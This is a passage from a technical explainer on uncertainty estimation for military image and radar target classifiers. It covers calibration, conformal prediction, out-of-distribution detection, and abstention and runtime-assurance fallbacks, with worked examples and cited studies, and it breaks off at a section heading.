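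Softmax also divides 100% among the classes in the training set, with no share for "none of these". If the object is a rock or a new type of launcher, the known vehicles still receive all of the probability. Only the differences between the raw scores matter, so scores of −5, −9 and −10 also give 97.6%, even if low scores for every class mean that none fits. Energy scores, which are used to detect unfamiliar inputs, retain the overall level of the raw scores. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports that when networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters, most of the methods compared still gave high confidence.

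*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that one large family of networks gives high confidence on very distant inputs. These networks are built from ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw scores change linearly with the input. A straight path in almost any direction eventually enters a region that never ends. From there, the gaps between the scores grow with distance, and confidence approaches 100% for the same reason as in the doubling example.

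The proof does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that adding a suitably designed extra class prevents this overconfidence on inputs very far from the training data. A new launcher is a harder case because it is not that far from the training data. It has wheels, a hull and a tube, and its real resemblance to a known vehicle may be enough to produce a high score.

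### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In symbols, for every confidence level *p*:

P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

The same definition applies to any model that attaches probabilities to its answers, including a language model. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower.

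The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
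|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 43 | 86% | 10 points | 5 points |

The ECE is 9%. Guo and colleagues found that most networks had an ECE of 4% to 10% on familiar data. If Simpson's 90% was an average confidence score, the Air Force program had an ECE of at least 65%, because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

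A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If 30% of vehicles are tanks, a model that answers "tank, 30%" for every image is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one vehicle from another. Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the test images, so a developer's statement that a model is calibrated means little without a description of the test conditions.

### Temperature scaling and ensembles

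Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training. The developer sets aside some labelled images, leaves the network unchanged and divides all its raw scores by a single number, the temperature *T*. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest loss on those images, and the system uses it for every new image. With *T* = 2, the scores of 5, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "tank" drops from 97.6% to 82.1%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy is unchanged.

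This works well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of one network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) also reports a drop, from 4.16% to 1.14%, for a standard network on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. However, Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to set the temperature come from the same distribution as later images. Because the temperature is one fixed number, it does not change when later images contain snow or a new viewing angle.

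An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. When an ensemble of three networks receives an image of an unfamiliar vehicle, each network computes its own probabilities, and the system averages them.

| | Tank | Truck | Launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Network B | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Network C | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Average | 52% | 31% | 17% |

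Networks A and B are both confident, but they disagree, so the ensemble's confidence is only 52%. The networks mostly agree on familiar images because they were all trained to give the same answers to images like those. Their training did not constrain their answers to unfamiliar images, so those answers can differ.

If every network in an ensemble has learned the same shortcut, they will all make the same mistake, and the averaged confidence score will be as high as the individual scores. In Shaya's library experiment, for instance, the steep viewing angle was itself a clue to certain vehicles, and any network trained on that library could learn to use it. Ensembles also multiply the computing required by the number of networks, which matters on a small drone.

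### How the two methods hold up under distribution shift

In a classic comparison, Ovadia and colleagues distorted ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They then measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on each of the 80 resulting test sets.

| Method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded on a quarter of the test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.2% | 16.4% |
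| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped a little, and the ensemble helped much more. In a related test on CIFAR-10, a single network with twice as many filters showed no such benefit, so the gain did not come from size alone. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit. Still, the ensemble's expected calibration error was above 11% on a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 test sets.

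These networks are now old, and the distortions were artificial. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Ensembles of only three models were again among the best remedies, and they worked best on the changed data when the researchers calibrated each model before averaging.

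Roschewitz and colleagues found an easy way to make single models better calibrated under shift. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used to set the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. The textures presumably helped by raising the temperature. On several tasks, though, they made single models worse calibrated on familiar images, and they often harmed ensembles. A force that expects new conditions might accept somewhat less accurate confidence scores in familiar ones, but it has to choose before it knows which conditions it will meet.

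Results were much less encouraging for overhead images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on the unaltered images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, while almost all the models became overconfident. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when cloud covers the whole image, but a calibrated model would lower its confidence to match.

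Setting the temperature on 400 clear images did not help. Under medium cloud, the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images had an average ECE of 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after it. Ensembles helped only partly, and for one encoder they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. This is a weak test of ensembles, however, because the five members shared one encoder and differed only in the simple classifier on top. Their predictions could therefore differ far less than those of the independent networks of Ovadia and colleagues. A more elaborate classifier, based on a statistical method called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

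Lehmann and colleagues also suggest that confidence stayed high because the classifier's input barely changed. When cloud or noise damaged an image, encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced features that changed little, even though the features had lost much of the information needed for the right answer. The classifier therefore gave nearly the same confidence as before. In about 14% of these encoders' test results, the features changed by an unusually large amount and the classifier gave a wrong answer with confidence above 90%, compared with 6% for encoders trained on ordinary photographs. The evidence is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

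*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that some models that combined optical and radar images were still overconfident in cloudy areas, even though radar can penetrate cloud.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models are not always overconfident. Three newer networks with extensive earlier training, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. Distribution shift raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, as it does in older networks, but this partly offset their underconfidence. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, their ECE fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, while that of older networks rose by 2 to 5. Temperature scaling could make calibration worse under shift, because it corrected the underconfidence on familiar images that would otherwise have offset the shift's effect. Under the strongest distortions,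 it raised EVA's ECE by 3.4 points.

That advantage may not carry over to military sensors. When Hekler and colleagues adapted such networks to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with the error rate as the images got worse. They attribute the good results on ImageNet to earlier training on vast numbers of similar images. Radar images of military vehicles are scarce and look nothing like web photographs, so they are closer to the medical case than to ImageNet.

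There is little direct evidence from military radar. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared calibration methods on MSTAR radar images and found that two standard ones, isotonic regression and Bayesian binning, helped little or made calibration worse. In the usual MSTAR test, conditions barely differ between the training and test images, so this result does not show how well the methods would work in a new scene. For object detectors in general, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) concludes that calibration often breaks down in a new setting, to a degree that varies with object class and size, and that it is difficult to repair without labelled images from that setting. A force is unlikely to have such images in the first days of an offensive.

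### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, such as "tank or truck", designed to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. It can therefore work even with a badly calibrated network.

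A developer might want sets of labels that include the true one 90% of the time, and have 99 labelled images that the network did not train on. For each image, the developer computes a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true label fits the network's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gave the true label. The developer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as the threshold. If that threshold is 0.80, the set for a new image includes every label that scores at most 0.80, meaning the network gave it a probability of at least 20%. If the network gives "tank" 55%, "truck" 30% and "launcher" 15%, the set is "tank or truck".

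The guarantee follows from a counting argument. The new image's score for its true label and the other 99 scores make 100 in total. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label whenever that score is among the lowest 90, which has a 90% chance of happening. An overconfident network gives low probabilities to the true labels it misses, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. A poor network therefore produces large, vague sets, but they still contain the true label at the guaranteed rate.

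*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) stresses that the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With only 99 images, an unlucky draw can easily leave the true rate a few points below 90%.

### Where the guarantee fails

The counting argument fails when new images differ from the calibration images. Suppose all 99 calibration images show vehicles at an oblique angle, and the aircraft's camera now points straight down. The network might give a launcher 97.6% for "tank" and 0.7% for "launcher". The set would be "tank" alone, which looks like a precise answer. If this happens with six launchers in ten, the sets for launchers contain the correct label only 40% of the time, whatever target the developer chose. If a vehicle's type is missing from the list of labels, no set can contain the correct answer.

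The guarantee can also hold on average while failing completely for one group. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), a summary of a workshop for the US Army, reports this objection from the computer scientist Aaron Roth. If 50 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, and the sets contain the true label for 900 of the other 950 vehicles but for none of the launchers, the overall rate is exactly 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. No method can fully remove this problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

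### Weighted and group-wise versions

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses the change in conditions. It weights each calibration image by how common such images are in use divided by how common they were in the calibration data. Suppose 9 of the 99 calibration images show snow, but half the images in use do. Each snowy image then gets a weight of 5.5 and each clear one a weight of 0.55. The threshold becomes the lowest score with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it, counting the new image's own weight in the total.

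The correction has a price, because a few images now determine most of the result. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) gives a formula for the effective sample size, which serves as a warning sign when it is far below the real one:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the snow example this is about 33, so the 99 images are worth only a third as many. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* describes a case in which one group is 21 times as common in use as in calibration. Some standard guarantees are then only as strong as they would be with a calibration set 1/21 the size.

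*KMM-CP* (2026) gives three conditions for the weighted guarantee: the developer must know the weights exactly, a given image must have the same chance of each label in use as in calibration, and the calibration data must include every kind of input that occurs in use. The third condition fails in the cases that matter most here. If no calibration image shows a vehicle from above, the developer has no such image to give more weight to. The second condition fails when an enemy starts hiding launchers under ordinary truck covers.

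In practice, developers have to estimate the weights from unlabelled images of the new conditions, which are much easier to get than labelled ones. These estimates contain errors, and researchers have only begun to describe their effect theoretically. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) cites work from 2024 that still listed part of this question as an open problem. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a separate result from 2023 that limits how far the success rate can fall when nobody can specify the shift exactly. The limit depends on how much the two distributions differ, so it guarantees little after a large change.

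*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) points out that weighting restores coverage only on average, not for particular kinds of input, and that most methods that guarantee coverage for particular kinds assume no distribution shift. The basic method of that type computes a separate threshold for each group, such as each viewing angle or type of terrain. The developer has to choose the groups beforehand and collect labelled examples of each. For a 90% target, each group needs at least nine examples, which may be hard to find for a rare launcher. With fewer, the method can guarantee coverage only by including every possible label in its prediction set.

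Groups also overlap, since one image can show a launcher, in snow, from above. At the Army workshop, Roth presented a method that aims for the target rate in every group on a list, including overlapping ones, and that tolerates unexpected shifts. It adjusts its thresholds as new examples arrive, so that the rate in each group approaches the target over a long series. This requires the correct label after each prediction, which in targeting may arrive weeks later or never. The method also doesn't guarantee the target rate for the first few images after the enemy changes its equipment.

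## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and deciding what happens next

Corrected confidence scores and conformal sets assume that the right label is on the classifier's list. A system that may encounter a type of launcher that isn't on the list also needs to detect images unlike its training data. An out-of-distribution detector gives each image an unfamiliarity score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Most detectors are "post-hoc", meaning developers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it.

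### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector flags an image when the network's confidence score, the largest softmax probability max p_k, falls below a threshold. The idea is that a network will often spread its probability over several classes when none of them fits. But as the softmax examples showed, a network can also assign a probability of 97.6% to one class when the vehicle is unfamiliar.

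The score also flags familiar images that are ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Networks classified these photographs with unusually high uncertainty, even though they came from the same collection as the training images. A radar image of a tank parked against a truck could be flagged for the same reason.

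The energy score uses the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

E = −ln(e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*_K))

A lower energy means a more familiar image. Two images can have the same confidence and very different energies.

| Raw scores | Confidence in the top class | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 97.6% | −5.0 |
| 2, −2, −3 | 97.6% | −2.0 |

Each raw score in the lower row is 3 less than the one above it, which leaves the confidence unchanged but raises the energy by 3. A detector with an energy threshold of −3 accepts the upper image and flags the lower one.

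A weakness of energy is that the usual training loss, like softmax, does not depend on the overall level of the raw scores. Training therefore does not require familiar images to get high raw scores, though they tend to, and a new launcher that resembles a known vehicle may score just as high.

### Distances from the training images

Before its last layer, a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Distance scores compare a new image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the image lies from the centre of each class, and the detector keeps the smallest result:

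D(*x*) = min over classes *c* of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

Here φ is the new image's feature list, μ_c is the average list for class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. Dividing by that variation gives more weight to deviations in normally stable features. Suppose that, among tanks, one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 4. An image 4 units from the tank average has a distance of 16 if it differs along the stable feature, but 1 if it differs along the variable one.

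The method assumes that each class forms a single cluster around its centre, with the same shape for every class. It also uses every feature, although only some of them separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues improved detection substantially by keeping only the most useful features, but these differed between sets of unfamiliar images, so a developer would have to know in advance what the system will encounter in order to choose them.

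Nearest-neighbour detection drops the assumption about clouds. It scales every feature list to the same length and measures the distance from the new image to its *k*-th closest training image:

D_k(*x*) = ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*k*-th nearest training image)‖

The developer sets the threshold using the training images. With 10,000 images and a tolerated false-flag rate of 1%, the developer sorts the images' neighbour distances from smallest to largest and uses the 9,900th. This method works when a class forms two clusters, such as tanks with the turret forward and tanks with it reversed. A Mahalanobis detector would classify a point midway between the clusters as typical, but the neighbour method would flag it because it has no close neighbours. However, the system must store the training features and search them for every image, which takes memory and time on a small drone.

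Both distances depend on what the classifier has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes barely better than guessing. Training a network to tell tanks from trucks likewise does little to make it keep the details that distinguish two types of tank.

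### Reconstruction error in radar

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Trained only on familiar inputs, it should rebuild those well and others badly, so the squared difference between the input *x* and the rebuilt version *x̂* can serve as the unfamiliarity score:

s(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the underlying assumption that familiar inputs vary in only a few basic ways, which the compressed form can capture. An autoencoder may still rebuild an unfamiliar input accurately, especially a simple one. The reconstruction error is also summed over the whole image, so a small but important change, such as an added launch tube, may contribute less than ordinary radar noise.

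Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, applied the method to radar at sea. They trained an autoencoder only on receiver noise and clutter (unwanted echoes from sea waves), and treated targets as unfamiliar inputs. A radar echo has a strength and a phase (its position within the radio wave's cycle), and changes in phase from pulse to pulse reveal motion towards or away from the radar. The autoencoder therefore worked with complex numbers, which represent both strength and phase. The researchers set the threshold on separate target-free data so that 1% of clutter samples would raise an alarm.

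In simulated clutter with occasional strong spikes and added noise, at most target speeds the autoencoder detected targets 2 to 3 decibels weaker than an established adaptive detector could. Three decibels is a factor of two in signal power. But on unprocessed data from two recordings of real sea clutter from the South African coast, the autoencoder alone did worse than the established detector for targets with no motion towards or away from the radar, where sea echoes are strongest.

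It improved after "whitening", which rescales each echo using the statistics of neighbouring ranges. The researchers also combined the two detectors. They converted each score into a p-value, the chance that clutter alone would produce a score at least as high, and computed:

S = −[w ln(p_classical) + (1 − w) ln(p_autoencoder)]

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the established detector contributes to the combination. After whitening, the combination needed about 1 to 2 decibels less signal than the established detector alone in one recording and 0.5 to 1 decibel less in the other. On unprocessed data from the second recording, one version of the combination did slightly worse than the established detector alone.

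These are useful gains in finding weak targets, but the target echoes followed a mathematical model, and the 1% false-alarm rate holds only while the sea resembles the calibration data. The score also does not identify the target, so a buoy and a new type of patrol boat could both raise an alarm. *GEPC* (2026) uses the term in the same way for SAR, with empty sea as the familiar input and ships as the unfamiliar one. A good result in such a test does not show that a system can recognise a ship as a new type.

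### Measuring a detector

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairings of a familiar image with an unfamiliar one, so the AUROC is 0.83.

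AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a fielded system uses one. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. The name is confusing for readers used to target detection, because a "false positive" here is a missed unfamiliar input, while a false alarm is a familiar input that the detector flags.

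The rarity of unfamiliar inputs doesn't affect either measure, just as it doesn't affect recall, but it does affect the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the FPR@95 is 40%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 flags are right, or about 11%, and the detector misses 40 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs.

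An FPR@95 of 40% is realistic for an ordinary network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet and tested on three collections of photographs quite unlike its classes.

| Score | FPR@95, nature photographs | FPR@95, textures | FPR@95, mixed photographs | Average FPR@95 | Average AUROC |
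|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 43.3% | 60.9% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 0.85 |
| Energy | 31.3% | 45.8% | 38.1% | 38.4% | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 73.8% | 42.8% | 72.2% | 62.9% | 0.74 |

Energy has the best average, but Mahalanobis distance does best on textures and worst on the other two collections. The ranking also depends on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, attribute much of the poor performance of early versions of Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet to features of unequal length, which later versions rescale. They found that the arrangement of a network's features helps predict which detectors will suit it. A shortlist chosen using that arrangement, without any unfamiliar data, came much closer to the best available detector's performance than any single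 fixed choice.

### Near and far unfamiliarity

Unfamiliar inputs are usually harder to detect when they resemble the training data. For a classifier trained on military vehicles, a new variant of a known tank is usually harder to flag as unfamiliar than a cow. An opponent's new equipment often resembles known equipment because designers reuse hulls, wheels and turrets.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the difference can be. The researchers built a test from 655 photographs that ImageNet's original labellers had assigned to one of its 1,000 classes by mistake. For example, a diesel locomotive was labelled "electric locomotive", and a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, was labelled "weasel". The researchers tried 21 detectors on EVA02-L, one of the most accurate classifiers, and reported the best result for each collection. With the threshold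 set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, the best detector wrongly accepted 1.2% of the photographs in a collection of plants, 16.9% in a well-known hand-checked collection and 65.0% of the near cases in the new test (these percentages are the FPR@95).

All these figures are optimistic because they use the best of 21 detectors, chosen after seeing the results, whereas an armed force must choose beforehand. The collection is also deliberately hard, because every photograph in it had already misled people. Some older tests were hard because they were flawed, with familiar objects in their "unfamiliar" photographs. On a cleaned sample of one wildlife collection, the best FPR@95 fell from 40.2% to 15.1%.

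A vision-language model, which compares an image with written labels, had the lowest FPR@95 on the new test, at 51.2%. The researchers gave it the names of the 1,000 familiar classes and a long list of other objects, including near relatives of each class, and flagged photographs as unfamiliar if they matched the other names better. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the figure fell to 6.0%, so the model could distinguish most of these objects once it had their names. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports the same difficulty with near cases for another vision-language method, which had an FPR@95 of 60.9% on them and 18.2% on textures.

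Far cases are sometimes harder to detect than near ones. In *AOE* (2026), maximum softmax on a network trained on CIFAR-100 had an FPR@95 of 54.8% for near images and 58.7% for far ones. An object detector must also locate an object before it can flag it as unfamiliar. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that detectors locate near unknown objects more easily than far ones but more often mistake them for known objects. A system could therefore label the new tank variant as an old tank and fail to locate the cow.

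Developers sometimes fit a detector to sample unfamiliar images to improve it, which can make its test results misleading. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compares two ways of checking such a detector. The usual check uses new images from the same collection as the samples, while Lee and Kang's uses images from a collection not used in the fitting.

| Detector | Familiar classes | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, new collection |
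|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to unfamiliar images | ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Fitted to all features | ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| No fitting to unfamiliar images | CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Fitted to all features | CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on a new collection than the unfitted one, because it had learned to recognise the sample collection instead of unfamiliarity in general. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation collection did not cause this inflation, so modest tuning is safe. But a contractor who fits a detector to three captured vehicles should test it on a fourth. Even then, as *AP-OOD* (2026) acknowledges, most plausible unfamiliar inputs remain untested, and it is unclear how well results on chosen collections indicate general ability.

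There is little direct evidence from overhead imagery. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that out-of-distribution detection has received relatively little attention in remote sensing.

### Strangeness and error

Commanders mainly want to know whether a label is wrong, but detection scores measure how unusual an image is, or how unusual the classifier's response to it is. Critics argue that a detector therefore can't replace a measure of error, since a classifier can mislabel a familiar-looking tank and correctly label a strange image of one.

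A radar study by US Navy and Air Force researchers and a contractor supports the objection (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*). The team trained networks to recognise ten vehicle types from simulated SAR images, adding heavy random noise to the training images, which improved the networks' performance on real images. They applied nearest-neighbour detection, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images, and examined four of their 50 networks closely.

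| Test images | Share flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured by radar, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured by radar, about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged many more clean simulated images than measured ones, yet the networks classified the clean ones better. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. The detector worked well for inputs very unlike the training data, flagging every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method is not a good way to find data on which a classifier will fail.

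The clean images are a somewhat artificial case, because the networks had trained only on noisy images and clean ones were bound to look unfamiliar. The steep-angle set had only 114 images of two vehicle types. Despite these limitations, the results still contradict a general rule that more flags mean more errors.

Among the measured images at similar angles, however, all four networks were less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones, by 10 to 24 percentage points. The least accurate network was right on 52% of flagged images and 76% of unflagged ones. Still, more than half of its errors, about 223 of 417, were on unflagged images.

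The most important reply to the objection is that its strength depends on the kind of shift. When snow or a new angle changes how a known vehicle looks, the classifier may still label it correctly, and a flag may be unnecessary. When an object belongs to a new class, the classifier has no correct label to give it, so a correct flag always identifies an error. Detection is therefore best justified for new classes, although those that resemble known classes are also the hardest to detect.

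Developers can also use different scores to detect misclassifications and unfamiliar inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were best at catching ordinary misclassifications of familiar images. Other scores, including some based on distances between features, were better at detecting unfamiliar images. A system could run one score of each kind and show the analyst which one flagged the image.

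Detection may also work better where the shift reduces accuracy more. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, the median AUROC of every standard detector was within 0.01 of guessing. AUROC tended to rise with the gap between the model's error on unfamiliar materials and its error on familiar ones, so a low AUROC did not always mean that the detector had missed a serious loss of accuracy. Materials data differ greatly from radar images, so this evidence applies only indirectly to military use.

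Li, Lu and colleagues make a deeper criticism. In their view, a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't reliably reveal whether an image comes from outside them, because it never had to learn the difference. They tested several proposed remedies:

- Larger networks with more training data improved detection slowly. Even the largest one tested left over 5% of near-case error that no score based on its features could remove.
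- Methods that measure disagreement among plausible models, as ensembles do, became less useful as familiar training data increased. With enough data the models agree with one another, even about images of something new.
- Training a network to be uncertain about sample outliers improved detection on most tests but cut its accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.
- Adding an "other" class worked only for objects like those in its training images. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other", a network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which resembled the porcupines among its known classes.

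The outlier result matters most for a military classifier, which has to recognise a known tank under snow and reject an unknown launcher. Tamang and colleagues argue that models need both abilities. Li, Lu and colleagues show that a developer can improve one at the expense of the other. A detector's test report should therefore include accuracy on altered images of known vehicles as well as AUROC.

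The evidence supports treating a flag as a reason to doubt that the classifier's test score applies to an image, and the absence of a flag as only weak evidence that the label is right.

### Withholding an answer

The simplest response to a flag is abstention, in which the system withholds its answer and passes the case to a person or another system. Abstention trades completeness for accuracy. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk, in this context, is the error rate among those answers:

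coverage = answers given ÷ all inputs

risk = wrong answers given ÷ answers given

A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the error rate on the inputs a system answers, against coverage, the share of inputs it answers. The evaluator ranks the inputs from most to least trustworthy, by confidence or a detection score, and calculates the risk as the system answers more of them. If a system ranks ten images and would be wrong on the fifth, eighth and tenth, its risk is zero when it answers only the first four and 30% when it answers all ten.

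| Images answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The average risk over all ten levels of coverage, known as the area under the risk-coverage curve, is about 13%. It would be about 6% if the same three errors had ranked last, and 63% if they had ranked first. The area is therefore smaller when the confidence score ranks errors below correct answers. An overconfident classifier can still do well on this measure, because only the order of its confidence scores matters.

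This measure partly answers the objection about strangeness because it depends on the errors a score prevents. Rainey and colleagues' results give single points on such curves. If their least accurate network had withheld its answers on flagged measured images, its coverage would have been 70% and its accuracy would have risen from 69% to 76%. On clean simulated images, the same rule would have cut another network's coverage to 8% and lowered its accuracy from 91% to 83%.

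A commander can't use a curve drawn from familiar test images to predict coverage in new conditions. If snow makes most images look unusual, a threshold that withheld 5% of answers in testing may withhold most of them on the first day of a winter offensive.

### Handing over to a simpler system

Some systems can't wait for a person, and a drone in flight has to do something while its classifier abstains. Runtime assurance places a capable but unpredictable model alongside a simpler, more dependable one, and a monitor decides in real time which of them to use. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests four checks for the monitor:

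- whether the system is in a state that was rare or absent in training;
- whether the input lies outside the range of the development data;
- whether the output lies outside the range seen during training;
- whether a very small change in the input would change the output.

An unfamiliarity score can check the input. The fallback depends on the task. A navigation system might hold its course and altitude, and a target classifier might report "vehicle, type unknown" with a position. For autonomous weapons, the guidebook describes a Pentagon rule that reviewers must apply before formal development begins. Under this rule, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within a time consistent with the commander's intent must obtain further orders or end the engagement.

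Runtime assurance helps only if the monitor switches to the fallback at the right times and the fallback is good enough. The detector described earlier flags 5% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose the main model is wrong on 4% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while the fallback is wrong on 15% of both. Suppose also that, within each group, errors are equally likely on flagged and unflagged inputs. The results for 10,000 inputs are as follows.

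| | 1% of inputs unfamiliar | 20% of inputs unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 555 | 1,600 |
| Correct flags | 60 (11%) | 1,200 (75%) |
| Errors by the main model alone | 456 | 1,520 |
| Errors with monitor and fallback | 483 | 1,024 |

In the quiet period, the monitor slightly increases the number of errors because it sends hundreds of familiar inputs to the weaker fallback model. When unfamiliar inputs become common, the monitor prevents about a third of the errors. It may still be worth using in the quiet period if the fallback model's mistakes are less harmful, as answering "type unknown" is less harmful than wrongly reporting a "launcher".

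The guidebook warns that the arrangement makes testing harder, because the combination can fail in ways that neither model does alone. Testers must show that the monitor detects in real time when the main model is unreliable, that the system switches promptly and reliably in both directions, and that the fallback performs adequately on the cases it receives. Those cases are harder than average, so the fallback's score on ordinary test images will probably overstate its performance. The system also needs enough electrical power and cooling to run all the parts. If the fallback is a person, the tests must cover attention, fatigue, bias and response time.

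### The cost of frequent abstention

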